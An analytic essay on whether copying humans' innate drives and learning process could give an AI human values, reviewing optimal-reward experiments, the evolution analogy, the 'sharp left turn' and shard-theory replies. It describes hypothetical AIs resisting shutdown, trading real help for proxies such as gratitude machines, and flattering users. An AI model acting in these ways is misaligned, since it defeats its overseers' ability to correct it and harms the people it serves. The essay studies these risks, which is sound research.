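Even if a brain has the concept of a grandchild, genes may have no way to attach a reward to it. Each brain has to learn the concept, and the genome doesn't fix which neurons will represent it, as in Byrnes's example of the mouse and the diving bird. Some AI safety researchers conclude that the genome can't directly access learned concepts in general. Babies are born with a blink reflex, because genes can specify the circuit for it, but without a fear of death as an abstract idea, even though avoiding death matters more for fitness than blinking does.

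One objection to this argument from evolutionary psychology is that genes don't need to locate anything in an adult brain. If a variant builds a slightly different brain and the animal does better as a result, the variant will spread, no matter how obscure the path from gene to behaviour. We can't read the shape of a hand off the genome either, but people reliably grow hands. Animals also reliably respond to predators, mates and relatives, which suggests that brain development doesn't restrict selection very much.

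Selection can shape behaviour without relying on a concept, as the objection says, but the animals' responses tend to begin with something an innate system can detect, such as a smell, a face or a movement. Selection's failures would also be hard to notice. Suppose a species of frog could learn that an undercurrent was deadly but had no sensory cue for it. Selection might be unable to produce an innate fear of the undercurrent, and biologists would see only the many dangers the frogs did avoid.

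I take the defensible claim to be weaker than "inaccessible".

Genes can influence what people come to care about by rewarding cues that usually accompany it, but they can't easily attach a reward to a precise abstract idea. They can produce, for example, a grandmother's fondness for the child on her lap. A wish for the largest possible number of descendants is much harder to produce, because no sight or smell reliably accompanies that outcome.

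### Drives as a correction for ignorance

Samuelson and Swinkels have a simple model of why a person with imperfect knowledge should enjoy eating for its own sake. The person can accept or refuse an option, such as a meal. Let *p* be their true chance of surviving to reproduce if they accept, and *q* their chance if they refuse. Accepting is better for fitness when *p* − *q* is positive, but the person has only an estimate of this difference, δ. Reproducing is worth 1 to them, and eating may have an extra value of its own, *y*. They eat when

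y + δ > 0

Someone who cares only about reproducing has *y* = 0. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that *y* = 0 is best if the person processes information flawlessly, and that some other value is almost always better if the processing is flawed.

For example, suppose a hunter has never lived through a famine and underestimates the value of body fat. He thinks another meal would lower his chances by 0.01, when it would raise them by 0.04. With *y* = 0, he refuses it. If he enjoys food enough to have *y* = 0.03, he rightly eats it. But the same enjoyment will also lead him to eat spoiled meat that he correctly estimates would lower his chances by 0.02. With these numbers, the enjoyment raises his fitness overall if the first kind of meal is more than half as common as the second.

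The best value of *y* therefore depends on what people fail to understand as well as on how important an activity is. Samuelson and Swinkels say that people who like sex and know that courtship leads to it don't need a separate liking for courtship. They also use the model to explain temptation. Ancestral hunters could learn a lot about whether a particular hunt was dangerous, but they could learn little from their own experience about the risk of famine. It may have been best for them to feel worse when they left food in front of them uneaten, because this pushed them to eat available food without pushing them into reckless hunts. A diner who wishes he had never seen the dessert trolley may have inherited a feeling like this. The model shows that such a feeling could be useful, but not that it evolved for this reason.

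### The optimal reward problem

Computer scientists have put the question in a more general form. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, and then Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, ask which reward function would give a learning agent the highest fitness. In the notation used earlier, the *optimal reward problem* is to find

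R* = arg max over R of 𝔼[F(h)]

Here *h* is the agent's whole life history. To evaluate a candidate R, one draws an environment from those the agent might face, lets the agent spend its life learning from R, and scores that life by F. The average score over many such lives is 𝔼[F(h)], and R* is the candidate with the highest average. The agent never receives F unless R contains it.

The candidate rewards always include a copy of F, so R* can't do worse than that copy. R* can do better if the agent can't turn a reward for fitness into behaviour that achieves it.

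In their first experiment, a simulated agent lived on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two randomly chosen corners. Its fitness was the number of times it ate. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate immediately. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. In one condition, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did during that time could raise its fitness directly.

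The best reward function for this condition gave 0.5 for being fed when both boxes were open and 0.3 when only one was. The penalty for being hungry was usually 0.05, but only 0.01 at the moment a box was opening. This made opening an empty box slightly rewarding by comparison, so the agent spent the first half of its life playing with boxes. By the time food appeared, it had learned to run between them efficiently. When reward depended only on eating, the best agent mostly waited near one box for it to close.

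The second experiment shows a larger effect. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and couldn't see a worm until it reached it. After the bird ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird learned a model of its world and planned with it, but it couldn't remember which corridors it had just checked. Singh and colleagues searched for the best mixture of a reward for eating and a reward for novelty:

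R = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

*c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating the action there after two steps earns half of the maximum novelty reward, and repeating it after a hundred steps earns 99 percent.

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
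| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best mixture found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that cared only about eating did much worse than one that moved at random. Its model led it to expect worms where it had found them before, so it got stuck. The most successful bird had a reward function that gave far more weight to novelty than to food.

These worlds are tiny, and the researchers included a reward for novelty because they expected it to help, so the results show only that the best R can be very different from F, not how often this happens in nature.

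### Limited foresight, memory and time

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether the agent's limitations explain the difference. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan, then searched for the best reward at each level of foresight. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved randomly whatever its reward. A bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead could always foresee reaching the worm, so rewarding only eating was optimal. At the levels in between, adding a reward for novelty helped, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

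A bird that kept track of the corridors it had searched ate 0.115 worms per step. With the best mixture of rewards, the forgetful bird ate 0.075, or about 65 percent as many. So a well-chosen drive made up for much, but not all, of the bird's poor memory.

Lack of time can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues note that a simple reward for eating would have worked in the box world if the agent had lived long enough and its environment had not changed. An actual agent has one life, and what it eats while still learning counts towards its fitness.

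Sorg and colleagues designed most of these worlds themselves, but they found the same pattern in Acrobot, a standard test in which an agent must swing a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line, in as few steps as possible. Rewarding the height of the tip produced faster learning than only penalizing each step, except when the agent represented the arm's position too coarsely to benefit. They conjecture that an agent without limitations would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels's proof for their simpler model.

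### Letting the rewards evolve

In the experiments above, the researchers searched for good rewards directly. Ackley and Littman (1991) instead used simulated evolution, in a world containing food, obstacles and carnivores. Each creature inherited two neural networks. An action network determined what the creature did, and its settings changed as the creature learned. An evaluation network rated how good the creature's situation was, and its settings stayed the same for life. The world contained no reward signal. A creature whose evaluation network gave high ratings to being near carnivores would get better at approaching them until one ate it.

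Populations survived more often with both learning and evolution than with either alone. Ackley and Littman then ran one successful population far past the original time limit, and it eventually died out. So inherited evaluations can serve a population well for a long time without guaranteeing its survival.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that these creatures' task was easier because their evaluation networks received signals for health and energy, which also determined which creatures died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy's own agents lived in abstract worlds with sixteen possible states and four actions, where nothing marked which features of a state mattered for fitness. Some populations still evolved fairly accurate evaluations. The evaluations also contained systematic distortions, which often made the agents behave better than accurate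 evaluations would have. Not every simulation went well, and the outcome depended heavily on the world and on how the agents learned.

Later researchers looked for quicker ways to find rewards, since trying every candidate is impractical in larger problems. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that improves an agent's reward in small steps during the agent's lifetime. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* builds on this work and gives the same reason for using a separate reward, namely that every practical agent has limited computation, data or ability to represent its world.

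### Good design or historical accident

A gap between R and F can therefore be part of the best available design. If human ancestors were like the forgetful bird, those who wanted only fitness might have left fewer descendants than those who enjoyed food, friendship and exploration. Calling the gap a failure of selection would then be misleading.

Yudkowsky's historical explanation has a different implication. If a planner devoted to grandchildren would have done better even 50,000 years ago, but selection couldn't reach that design by small steps, then human drives are a worse design that happened to be reachable. Both explanations could be partly true. The experiments support the first for simple agents, but they can't show whether it holds for ancestral humans, who could plan much further ahead than the bird. Nobody knows how well a human who planned for grandchildren above all else would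 have done.

On either explanation, selection fitted R to particular surroundings. The novelty reward worked because each new worm appeared in a different corridor. If worms had always reappeared in the same corridor, a bird with that reward would have wasted much of its life searching the others. The agent in the box world ran between boxes because an open box took about ten steps to close, longer than the trip to the other box. If boxes had closed sooner, the agent might have eaten more by staying put.

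Some rewards carry over to new surroundings. Sorg and colleagues tested a simulated bird in one world with a dark room, where it couldn't tell two squares apart, and in another where a fan blew it away from the worm. The best reward for each world included a penalty for being in places that the bird's model predicted badly. In the windy world, the reward chosen for the dark-room world produced 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 for the reward chosen for the windy world and 0.034 for a reward only for eating. But both worlds confused the bird in similar ways, and worms were equally good for it in both. The reward for sweetness is a harder case in a modern shop, because the connection between the reward and fitness has changed.

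The best R also depends on what the learner knows and can foresee. People can now find out what sugar does to them, so they no longer need a strong liking for it to make up for their ignorance, but they still have it. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, if the hunter's estimates became perfect while *y* stayed at 0.03, he would knowingly eat any meal that lowered his chances by less than 0.03.

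## The argument that evolution's failure makes the generator unreliable

Critics of copying the value generator see the mismatch between old drives and modern surroundings as a warning to anyone who plans to give a mind drives, let it learn and expect it to end up with the right values. Set out in steps, their argument runs:

1. Natural selection pressed hard for genetic fitness over a very long time.
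2. The humans it made do not pursue fitness.
3. The drives it gave them came apart from fitness once technology offered new options.
4. An AI with innate drives and a learning process would depart from its makers' aims in the same way.
5. So giving an AI drives and a learning process is an unreliable way to get the values its makers want.

The first three premises are fairly plausible, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth, especially on the words "in the same way".

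This numbered version is a reconstruction. The comparison with evolution comes largely from Yudkowsky and Soares, who apply it mostly to how companies train AI in general. Only some of their writing concerns copying human drives.

### The argument about training

Companies make today's AI systems mainly by *gradient descent*. A computer uses a formula called the *loss function* to score a large network's output, changes the network's numbers slightly in whichever direction improves the score, and repeats this many times. In the comparison, gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, the loss function to fitness, and the finished AI to a human.

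Yudkowsky argues in *AGI ruin* that training an AI very hard on an exact loss function doesn't give it the goal of satisfying that function in new circumstances. Fitness was a simple criterion and selection applied it strictly, but humans still don't pursue it. He is criticizing plans that assume an AI will come to want some simple concept if its makers optimize for that concept long enough.

He also explains why an AI's abilities might carry over to new circumstances when its goals don't. An animal that misjudges the distance between two branches will fall, whatever its goal, so mistaken beliefs tend to get corrected. A goal that produces the right behaviour in every training case but the wrong behaviour elsewhere gets no such correction. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Humans became able to land on the Moon, but their aims no longer matched genetic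 fitness, the criterion that had shaped them.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI's abilities improve sharply and the behavior it was trained to show breaks down. He expects capable minds to converge on similar ways of thinking, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but he sees nothing comparable that would make them converge on the goals their makers prefer. He imagines a company that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. Once its abilities improve sharply, the AI notices that it can achieve more of almost anything if nobody shuts it down, and it stops following its trained habits.

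One objection is that each step of training might improve an AI's goals along with its abilities. Soares replies in a follow-up post that many human abilities are stored in culture and textbooks rather than in genes. An AI may likewise gain abilities from sources that don't improve its goals. He expects that an AI trained to make diamonds would at some point do something else, much as humans "wandered off and invented birth control".

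Yudkowsky also worries about the timing of the human case. He estimates that farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human power, and people were still reproducing much as before. Contraception came very late, in a sudden burst of new technology. If AI follows the same pattern, its makers will learn little from a long record of good behaviour about what it will do with new powers.

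*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review, is less pessimistic, finding reasons for both reassurance and concern in an improved version of the analogy. It also presents the opposing argument, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI.

### Proxies of proxies

The fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplements describe how the gap between training and goals might arise. According to one supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, squirrels bury nuts because they have an urge to, plausibly without knowing that this will provide food in winter. The urge works well enough, although the few existing studies suggest that squirrels leave more than 70 percent of what they hide unrecovered. Beavers plug holes when they hear running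 water, and ignore visible leaks that an experimenter has silenced.

Yudkowsky and Soares call human desires "brittle proxies of proxies", since sweetness, for example, stood in for nutrition, which stood in for reproduction. They think gradient descent also tends to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour right away, whether or not the developers intended it. They suggest that an AI trained to paint a barn red might come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour in an AI that was much smarter or had more control over its surroundings.

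Yudkowsky and Soares give flattery as an example from existing systems. Developers wanted chatbots to help people, but training often rewarded answers that users liked. The training data didn't distinguish between helping people and getting them to say they had been helped. Yudkowsky and Soares think the chatbots acquired something like a basic drive to flatter, which is dangerous when a user is at risk of psychosis.

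Chatbot flattery is decent evidence that developers can end up with a proxy for what they wanted. But if the users who gave the ratings enjoyed flattery, the chatbots learned to do what earned reward, and the problem was a gap between what the developers intended and the reward they chose, R. This doesn't show that values drift away from a well-chosen R, which is what someone copying human rewards would most need to know.

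### Where they discuss human drives

*AGI ruin* comes closest to the copying proposal in a passage about an AI that would do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky says that human values are too complicated to teach such an AI on the first try, and that the data and learning method for doing so are also out of reach. This would count against copying the generator too, but the argument rests on complexity and having only one chance, so it would be just as strong if humans maximized fitness perfectly.

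*Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to the book, discusses where kindness came from. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that human ancestors needed to predict one another, and that the easiest way was for each to use its own brain as a model of other brains. Because this modeling is imperfectly separated from a person's own feelings, we wince when somebody else drops a rock on their toe. An AI that starts without a humanlike brain can't take this shortcut. It has no toes and feels no pain, so it has to learn about humans as things unlike itself, and it may predict their suffering well without sharing any of it.

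They also reject the idea that one could "raise the AI like a child". They argue that culture's effects depended on the exact makeup of human brains, and that a different kind of mind would have responded differently to the same upbringing. In a follow-up post, Soares dismisses in one sentence those who want to raise an AI compassionately instead of giving it a goal.

Soares, in *Niceness is unnatural*, considers a more developed version of this hope, in which an AI grows up among other agents, is rewarded for treating them well and so comes to care about them. He replies that a mind with a different architecture could respond very differently to the same incentives. Even minds that adopt some of their partners' goals can vary in how far they adopt them, how long their patience lasts and what kinds of cheating they notice. A very different mind might settle these details in a way that people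 wouldn't recognize as niceness.

These are good arguments against expecting kindness from a humanlike E alone. They apply less clearly to a proposal like Byrnes's, which would copy much of R and L too. If kindness depends on peculiar features of the human brain, designers have reason to reproduce those features and to worry about any they miss. Yudkowsky and Soares say little about an AI that has these features. They say that universal kindness is much more likely to appear in an alien society than in an AI trained to solve artificial problems and predict human text, but an AI with human social drives would be a different case from either.

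A commenter on Soares's post objects more generally to premise 4. Building an AI will resemble evolution in some ways and differ from it in others, and any successful method will use at least one of the differences. We therefore can't tell from the human case alone which methods use a difference well. The commenter also asks whether raising a child counts as a real example of developing an intelligence.

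Yudkowsky treats human evolution as the only known case in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence. Childhood is not another such case, because a child is born with innate rewards and a learning process. But an AI with copied drives would also start with both, so the billions of human childhoods may be a closer comparison for this proposal than evolution is.

### Birth control for kindness

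In the most forceful statement of their worry, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if AIs end up caring about kindness and friendliness in roughly the way humans care about genetic fitness, the AIs will eventually invent things that are to friendliness what birth control and DNA-free children are to fitness.

Contraception lets people keep the pleasure of sex without conceiving. An AI might similarly find a way to keep whatever it liked about helping people without helping them. For example, an AI that had come to value expressions of gratitude might fill warehouses with machines that thank it all day. It might also gladly replace humans with artificial creatures that are easier to please, which would be the equivalent of the DNA-free child. The AI could understand that its makers had wanted something else and do this anyway, just as people who learn about inclusive fitness keep using contraceptives.

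The comparison is also a reply to people who hope that a little kindness in AIs will be enough. The human desire for children is close to a desire for fitness, but it doesn't protect fitness from new technology. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a few AIs, out of many, might care slightly about humans and keep some of us on a small reserve. They consider this a terrible outcome to gamble on.

The conclusion follows if the AIs care about kindness the way humans care about fitness. There is some reason to expect this of an AI trained on approval, because approval is a proxy for help and an AI can win approval without helping. But an AI could also care about kindness the way kind people do. A woman who loves her friend wouldn't be content with a machine that thanked her in the friend's voice after the friend had died, because her love is for the friend. Developers who copy the source of human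 values hope for an AI that cares in this way. To show that they would fail, a critic has to explain why drives that give humans real concern for one another would make the AI want only the outward signs of that concern.

Human kindness does have some of the weakness that the comparison describes. Someone who crosses the road to avoid a beggar relieves the discomfort of pity without helping anybody. Soares notes that the desire to save a drowning child is strong only in certain situations. He imagines an AI that is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. If the AI noticed this inconsistency, it might resolve it by dropping niceness altogether, whereas a person might have extended it to people out of sight. So a faithful copy could inherit some proxies for kindness along with kindness itself. But the evidence for this comes from how people treat beggars and distant strangers,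 and their use of contraception adds very little to it.

### Three meanings of "unreliable"

The conclusion that the generator is unreliable could mean any of three things:

- **Infidelity:** the product does not share the objective of the process that selected it.
- **Unpredictability:** nobody could have foretold what the product would value.
- **Instability:** the product's conduct changes when it gets new options.

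A process can have one of these faults without the others. A factory that always makes left shoes when the owner ordered right ones is unfaithful to the order, but it is predictable and its shoes may last for years.

### Infidelity

The human case is about as clear an example of infidelity as a single case can be. Selection favoured F, and people have V. This is an objection to copying only if the makers of a copy would be in the same position as selection, searching for AIs that score well on some criterion and hoping that the winners would value the criterion itself.

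Designers who simply wrote down human rewards and let an AI learn from them wouldn't be doing this. They would be starting from what selection had already produced. (Whether that disposes of the charge is the subject of the next section.)

In practice the designers might also do some searching. Suppose they understand a fifth of the human social drives and look for the rest by testing thousands of candidate reward functions in a simulated village, keeping those whose AIs share food and keep promises. They would then be selecting for cooperative behaviour, just as Singh and colleagues selected for eating. Soares lists several traits that could serve the purpose kindness served for human ancestors, such as keeping up a reputation for honesty, having a mind that others can easily read, or merging completely with one's allies. An AI with any of these traits might do well in the village without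 caring about the villagers. The lesson of evolution would therefore apply to the part of R that the designers found by searching, but not to the part they copied.

### Unpredictability

In chapter 4 of the book, two aliens watch apes on the savannah and try to guess what their descendants will be like. Yudkowsky's best-known example of how they could go wrong is ice cream. According to Liu's summary in *I Ate Bear Fat to Prove a Point* (2025), aliens who had studied human evolution closely could work out that we would like fatty, sweet and salty food. But bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description better than ice cream does. Similarly, someone might know a great deal about how developers trained an AI and still not know what it would do if it got the chance to control the future.

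Liu tried the bear fat and found it surprisingly good. The discussion under the online version, *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes*, includes six tasters' scores out of ten. The bear fat and ice cream both averaged 8.5, and two of the six preferred the bear fat. Yudkowsky replied that the snack isn't popular in supermarkets, and suspected that some of his followers were determined to prove him wrong. Six people at one gathering can't settle what humans in general like, but the result does suggest that the aliens guessed human tastes fairly well and were mistaken about what humans would produce and sell.

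One commenter thinks the aliens could have avoided even that mistake with a little effort. Bears are hard to farm, so a species that wanted a lot of fat would get it from domesticated grazing animals, and sugar from plants would be easier to produce in bulk than honey. Cream is also easier to digest in quantity than pure fat. Other commenters object that this is much easier to see in hindsight. To predict chocolate ice cream from scratch, the aliens would need to know about the chemistry of Earth's plants, how mammals feed their young, the human nervous system and much else. The first commenter largely accepts this but thinks predicting it from scratch was the wrong task. The aliens could have abducted a few humans and fed them fat, or noticed the difference between cream and tallow thousands of years before the first ice cream shop opened.

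The example therefore supports a limited kind of unpredictability. Someone who knows the selection pressures can foresee the broad outline of what people will like but will probably get the details wrong. These errors matter a great deal if an AI's safety depends on the details.

To apply the argument to a copy, a critic needs the further premise that the copy's makers would know as little as the aliens did. But the makers, unlike the aliens, could see how human drives have already turned out. Someone who has met a few thousand people would not be surprised that the next one likes ice cream or loves her children. The premise becomes more plausible the more the AI differs from a human, because its makers can then infer less from their experience with people.

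Yudkowsky and Soares make two other points about predictability that apply even to a very good copy, the first of which concerns culture. They credit Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal standing, with an important part in ending most slavery. They doubt that humanity would have reached the same view by some other route, though they would like to think so. If they are right, V depends heavily on accidents in E, and designers who had copied R and L perfectly would still have to get the right history into the AI.

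The second is that people differ a lot in what they value. An engineer wants the same result every time, but the human generator has produced both saints and murderers. A perfect copy would presumably produce the same range.

How bad this is depends on what the designers need. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that a supermajority of people would choose for life on Earth to continue rather than for all of it to die. Human values look fairly predictable on that question, at least, but a designer may get only one AI, and it could share the minority's values.

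### Instability

The fall in birth rates is a clear change in behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares describe behaviour as an equilibrium between many inner forces, which can shift considerably when a mind gets smarter or its surroundings change.

But people didn't have to want different things for this to happen. A couple who use contraception may want sex, affection and two children, as many earlier couples did, but those wants now lead to fewer births. Soares observes in a footnote to *A central AI alignment problem*, as in his thought experiment about art, that people won't give up an enjoyment for the sake of fitness, however eager they are to make their beliefs more accurate. He means this as a warning that greater intelligence won't make an AI adopt its makers' objective, but it is also evidence that a human enjoyment can survive an enormous increase in human knowledge and power.

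Instability counts against a copy only if new options would change its conduct in ways that matter by the standard of human values, not just by the standard of fitness. This premise is easier to believe than those the other two charges need. An AI might be able to duplicate itself, edit its own feelings or manage without allies, none of which any human has been able to do. Human kindness developed among people who depended on each other, and it could turn into something else in a mind that depended on nobody.

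Soares gives two reasons for taking this seriously. The first is that power corrupts people, and a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an unfamiliar mind in a slightly different way that nobody would know to guard against. The second is that reflection can magnify small differences. He describes a person who enjoys sneering at rival groups but eventually reforms because of a faint doubt, even though the pleasure was much stronger. By contrast, an AI that was kind to individuals but drew ruthless conclusions whenever it thought about strategy in the abstract might decide that the abstract reasoning was correct and remove its kindness.

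An exact copy would have some of these dangers, since people are also corruptible and talk themselves into strange philosophies. But birth rates are a poor guide to how large the dangers are. How people have behaved after gaining great wealth or absolute power is better evidence of whether people stay kind when they gain new options.

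## The reply that the target is human values, not fitness

Defenders of copying can accept that natural selection favoured genetic fitness and produced people who want other things, but they deny that this matters. Someone who copies the value generator wants an AI with human values (V), and the human generator is the one process known to have produced them. Because the copier wants those values and not fitness, the mismatch between the two is no reason to reject the generator.

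Critics of this reply say that a process that arrived at human values by accident probably wouldn't arrive at them again. They also say the supposed success is circular, because human values would match themselves whatever they were.

### People as evidence

Quintin Pope, an AI safety researcher, gave the boldest version of this reply in an online discussion about changes of mind. He wrote that human values come from a failure of inner alignment and that only humans have them, which makes this kind of failure "the only process in the known universe to ever generate human values". Pope thought other researchers should ask how to bring about a failure that leads to values compatible with ours, instead of how to protect an AI from such failures. He no longer believed that evolution gave the brain a lot of specialized machinery for values, and suspected that evolution instead gave it a fairly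 simple way of learning them, which an AI might share.

Pope and his colleague Alex Turner develop the idea in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (2022). Billions of intelligent minds have formed values, and many care about other people. Something in each brain must produce these values. Nobody can describe it fully, but researchers who look for it know there is something to find. They can't be so sure when they ask, for example, how to make a purely mathematical model of an agent value diamonds, because the answer might never apply to a real machine.

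Turner and Pope think that many of their colleagues give up on this evidence too early. When asked why people are kind, these colleagues answer that selection favoured kindness. That may explain how the trait spread, but it doesn't explain what happens in a child's brain. Turner wants an explanation that names the reward circuits involved, the habits of thought they reinforced, and what the child had already learned about other people. He admits that he can supply only parts of it. In the notation used earlier, the colleagues' answer describes the step from F to R and L, but anyone copying the source of human values needs to understand the next step, g.

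Turner makes the same distinction in reply to a critic. He agrees, in a narrow sense, that evolution failed to align people with inclusive genetic fitness. But he is more interested in how the genome leads people to care about each other, and in how much the genes or the learning process could change before people stopped caring.

*Biomimetic alignment* asks whether evolution has already solved a counterpart of the AI alignment problem, between animals' genes and their nervous systems. Those who favor copying the source of human values would do better not to rely on this comparison. If success means that nervous systems serve genes, then fitness is again the standard, and modern humans do badly by it. Turner's version of the argument requires only that human genes regularly give rise to people who care about others.

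This version also draws on far more cases than human evolution, which happened only once. Turner points out that innate rewards have led to values billions of times, under slightly different conditions each time. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* argues that evolution never optimized human values directly, so it is a poor guide to how a training criterion relates to the values an AI learns. According to *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals*, evolution also had no way to intervene while a person was learning. If a child learned to enjoy something harmful, nothing corrected the reward, and at most the genes behind it became slightly rarer in the next generation.

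Pope (2023), in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, calls his approach *shard theory*, which studies how human values form and how developers might guide a similar process in AI. He thinks the human process isn't very complex and works on much the same principles as current machine learning. If so, designers would have less to copy than Byrnes expects, but the reply to the argument from evolution doesn't depend on whether he is right.

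### A sweetness drive in two environments

A small example shows how one step of the chain can fail while the other holds. All of its numbers are invented.

Suppose a person judges whether a food is rich in calories by how sweet it tastes. In the ancestral environment, the person judges 90 foods out of 100 correctly. In a modern shop, the person judges only 40 correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. This is because diet drinks are sweet but have almost no calories, while nuts, cheese and cooking oil have plenty of calories but aren't sweet. Suppose also that, in either environment, 98 out of 100 people born with the drive grow up to like sweet things.

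| | Ancestral environment | Modern environment |
|---|---|---|
| Foods on which sweetness gives the right verdict about calories | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| People with the drive who come to like sweet things | 98 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

A designer who wants an agent that seeks calories has to multiply the two rates. When the environment changes, the chance that a person likes sweet things and that sweetness correctly indicates a given food's calories falls from 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88 percent, to 0.98 × 0.40, or about 39 percent. A designer who wants an agent that likes sweet things needs only the rate in the second row, and succeeds 98 percent of the time in both environments.

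The example shows only that the two steps *can* differ in reliability, because the 98 is an assumption. It's also an easy case, since a liking for sweet things is very close to what the innate reward already responds to. Of the same 100 people, perhaps 15 will prefer lemon cake to any other dessert, and at most a few will treasure one particular grandmother's recipe. So the reliability of the second step depends on how precisely one describes the value. A designer who wants an AI to care about people needs to know how reliably normal social drives lead to that value. If only 60 of every 100 people with those drives came to care about strangers, the second step would be unreliable too, regardless of how well humans maximized fitness.

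The example also depends on the designer wanting something that the drive is known to produce. Yudkowsky thinks it would be hard to get an AI to pursue even a simple goal like duplicating a strawberry. According to a reader's summary of Pope's objections, Pope replies that people acquire many broad goals and none that single-minded, and that developers should let AIs start the same way and narrow their goals later. Human lives provide no evidence about whether this narrowing would work, though the advice may be good. Turner hopes that a good enough theory would let someone build an AI that makes diamonds, then adjust the process so that the next one presses green buttons forever. Childhood has never produced either result, so a designer who wants such goals can't rely on the human record.

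### The second bullet

Joe Collman, who took part in the same discussion, was suspicious of Pope's claim because the process that produced human values wasn't aiming at them. He expects a gun that can fire one bullet to be able to fire a second, but he doesn't expect the second to hit the first.

There are good reasons to think that rerunning human evolution would not produce human values again. Collman suspects that many different sets of values would serve fitness about equally well, so a rerun could settle on a different set. A world that was ideal by one set could be nearly worthless by another. People also shape the environment their descendants evolve in, so small early differences would grow. Collman wondered whether someone could run a toy version of evolution twice and ask how much the creatures from the first run would approve of the world made by those from the second, but he couldn't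 see how to get a meaningful answer at present.

Turner agrees that most runs of evolution would not produce human values, but he replies that nobody is proposing to run it again. He and Pope want to work out how values form in a brain, then recreate the important part of that process in an AI. They don't want to breed a population of AIs under ancestral pressures and hope that human values emerge.

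Rerunning selection and copying its product are different projects. To rerun selection, designers choose a criterion and some surroundings, search for agents that do well, and accept whatever innate rewards (R′) and learning process (L′) result. To copy the product, designers study the R and L that people already have and build R′ and L′ to resemble them. In both cases the AI then learns in some environment E′, and its values are g(R′, L′, E′). The bullet objection gives a reason to doubt that R′ will resemble R if designers leave this to a search, but not if they can inspect R and write it down.

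Fruit growers face a similar choice. A tree grown from a good apple's pip usually bears different and often worse fruit, because the pip has a new mixture of genes. Growers who want the same apple graft a cutting from the old tree onto new roots. The neighbour in the earlier example would be foolish to expect the farmer's apples from pips, but could sensibly ask for a cutting.

Some critics still treat the two projects as one. A commenter on Turner and Pope's essay says that empathy evolved because it was useful to our ancestors, that an AI won't face the same pressures, and that any plan relying on empathy is therefore hopelessly naive. Turner replies that the same reasoning would prove that aeroplanes can't fly, since they didn't evolve under selection for flight, and Pope adds that the Wright brothers didn't have to evolve birds again.

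These replies defeat the commenter's argument, but the comparison with flight makes copying look easier than it is. The Wright brothers could see at once whether a glider stayed up, and could build another if it didn't. Kindness is harder to test, and the makers of a very powerful AI may not get a second attempt. Aeroplane builders also had to know which features of a bird mattered, since aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Collman asks which parts of the human process designers could simplify or skip, and how they would find out. Turner says a correct theory of human values would tell them, but admits this leaves open how anyone would know the theory was correct. Copying would rely on knowledge of the brain instead of luck, but nobody has much of that knowledge yet.

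Collman has another objection, which also applies to copying. If the human process were run for some other kind of creature, he would expect the resulting creatures to care about their own kind, and humans might end up as their pets. Two mothers can share the value of putting their own child first and still fight over the last place at a school. Likewise, an AI could have human values in the sense that it wants for itself and other AIs what people want for themselves and other people. People already vary in whom they treat as one of their own. Some love a dog as they would a child, while others run factory farms. So designers who want an AI with human values also need to specify that it should care about humans.

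### Whether the match is circular

The second complaint in the bullet objection is that we call wherever the first bullet landed "human values", so it could not have missed. If an intelligent species had evolved to enjoy cruelty, its members could praise their own value generator in the same words Pope uses for ours. The human generator's perfect score therefore doesn't measure its *accuracy*, meaning how well it hits a target chosen in advance.

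But a copyist needs *repeatability*, meaning that the process gives similar results each time it runs. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is inaccurate, but its readings are repeatable, so someone who wants to get the same reading again can rely on it.

Repeatability isn't true by definition. Let V₀ stand for what people alive today value. The definition guarantees that today's people match V₀ as a group, but it says nothing about anyone else. A child *i* born next year will have the values

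Vᵢ = g(Rᵢ, Lᵢ, Eᵢ)

and these might be close to V₀ or far from it. If g were sensitive enough to tiny differences in its inputs, siblings would grow up with nothing in common, and the human generator would be useless to a copyist even though it had produced every human value there is. Each new generation tests whether this is so.

It is therefore circular to argue that the generator must be good at instilling the right values because humans have human values. Pope's slogan, read by itself, comes close to this argument. The claim that the generator gives similar results from one life to the next is not circular, because it is empirical and could be false.

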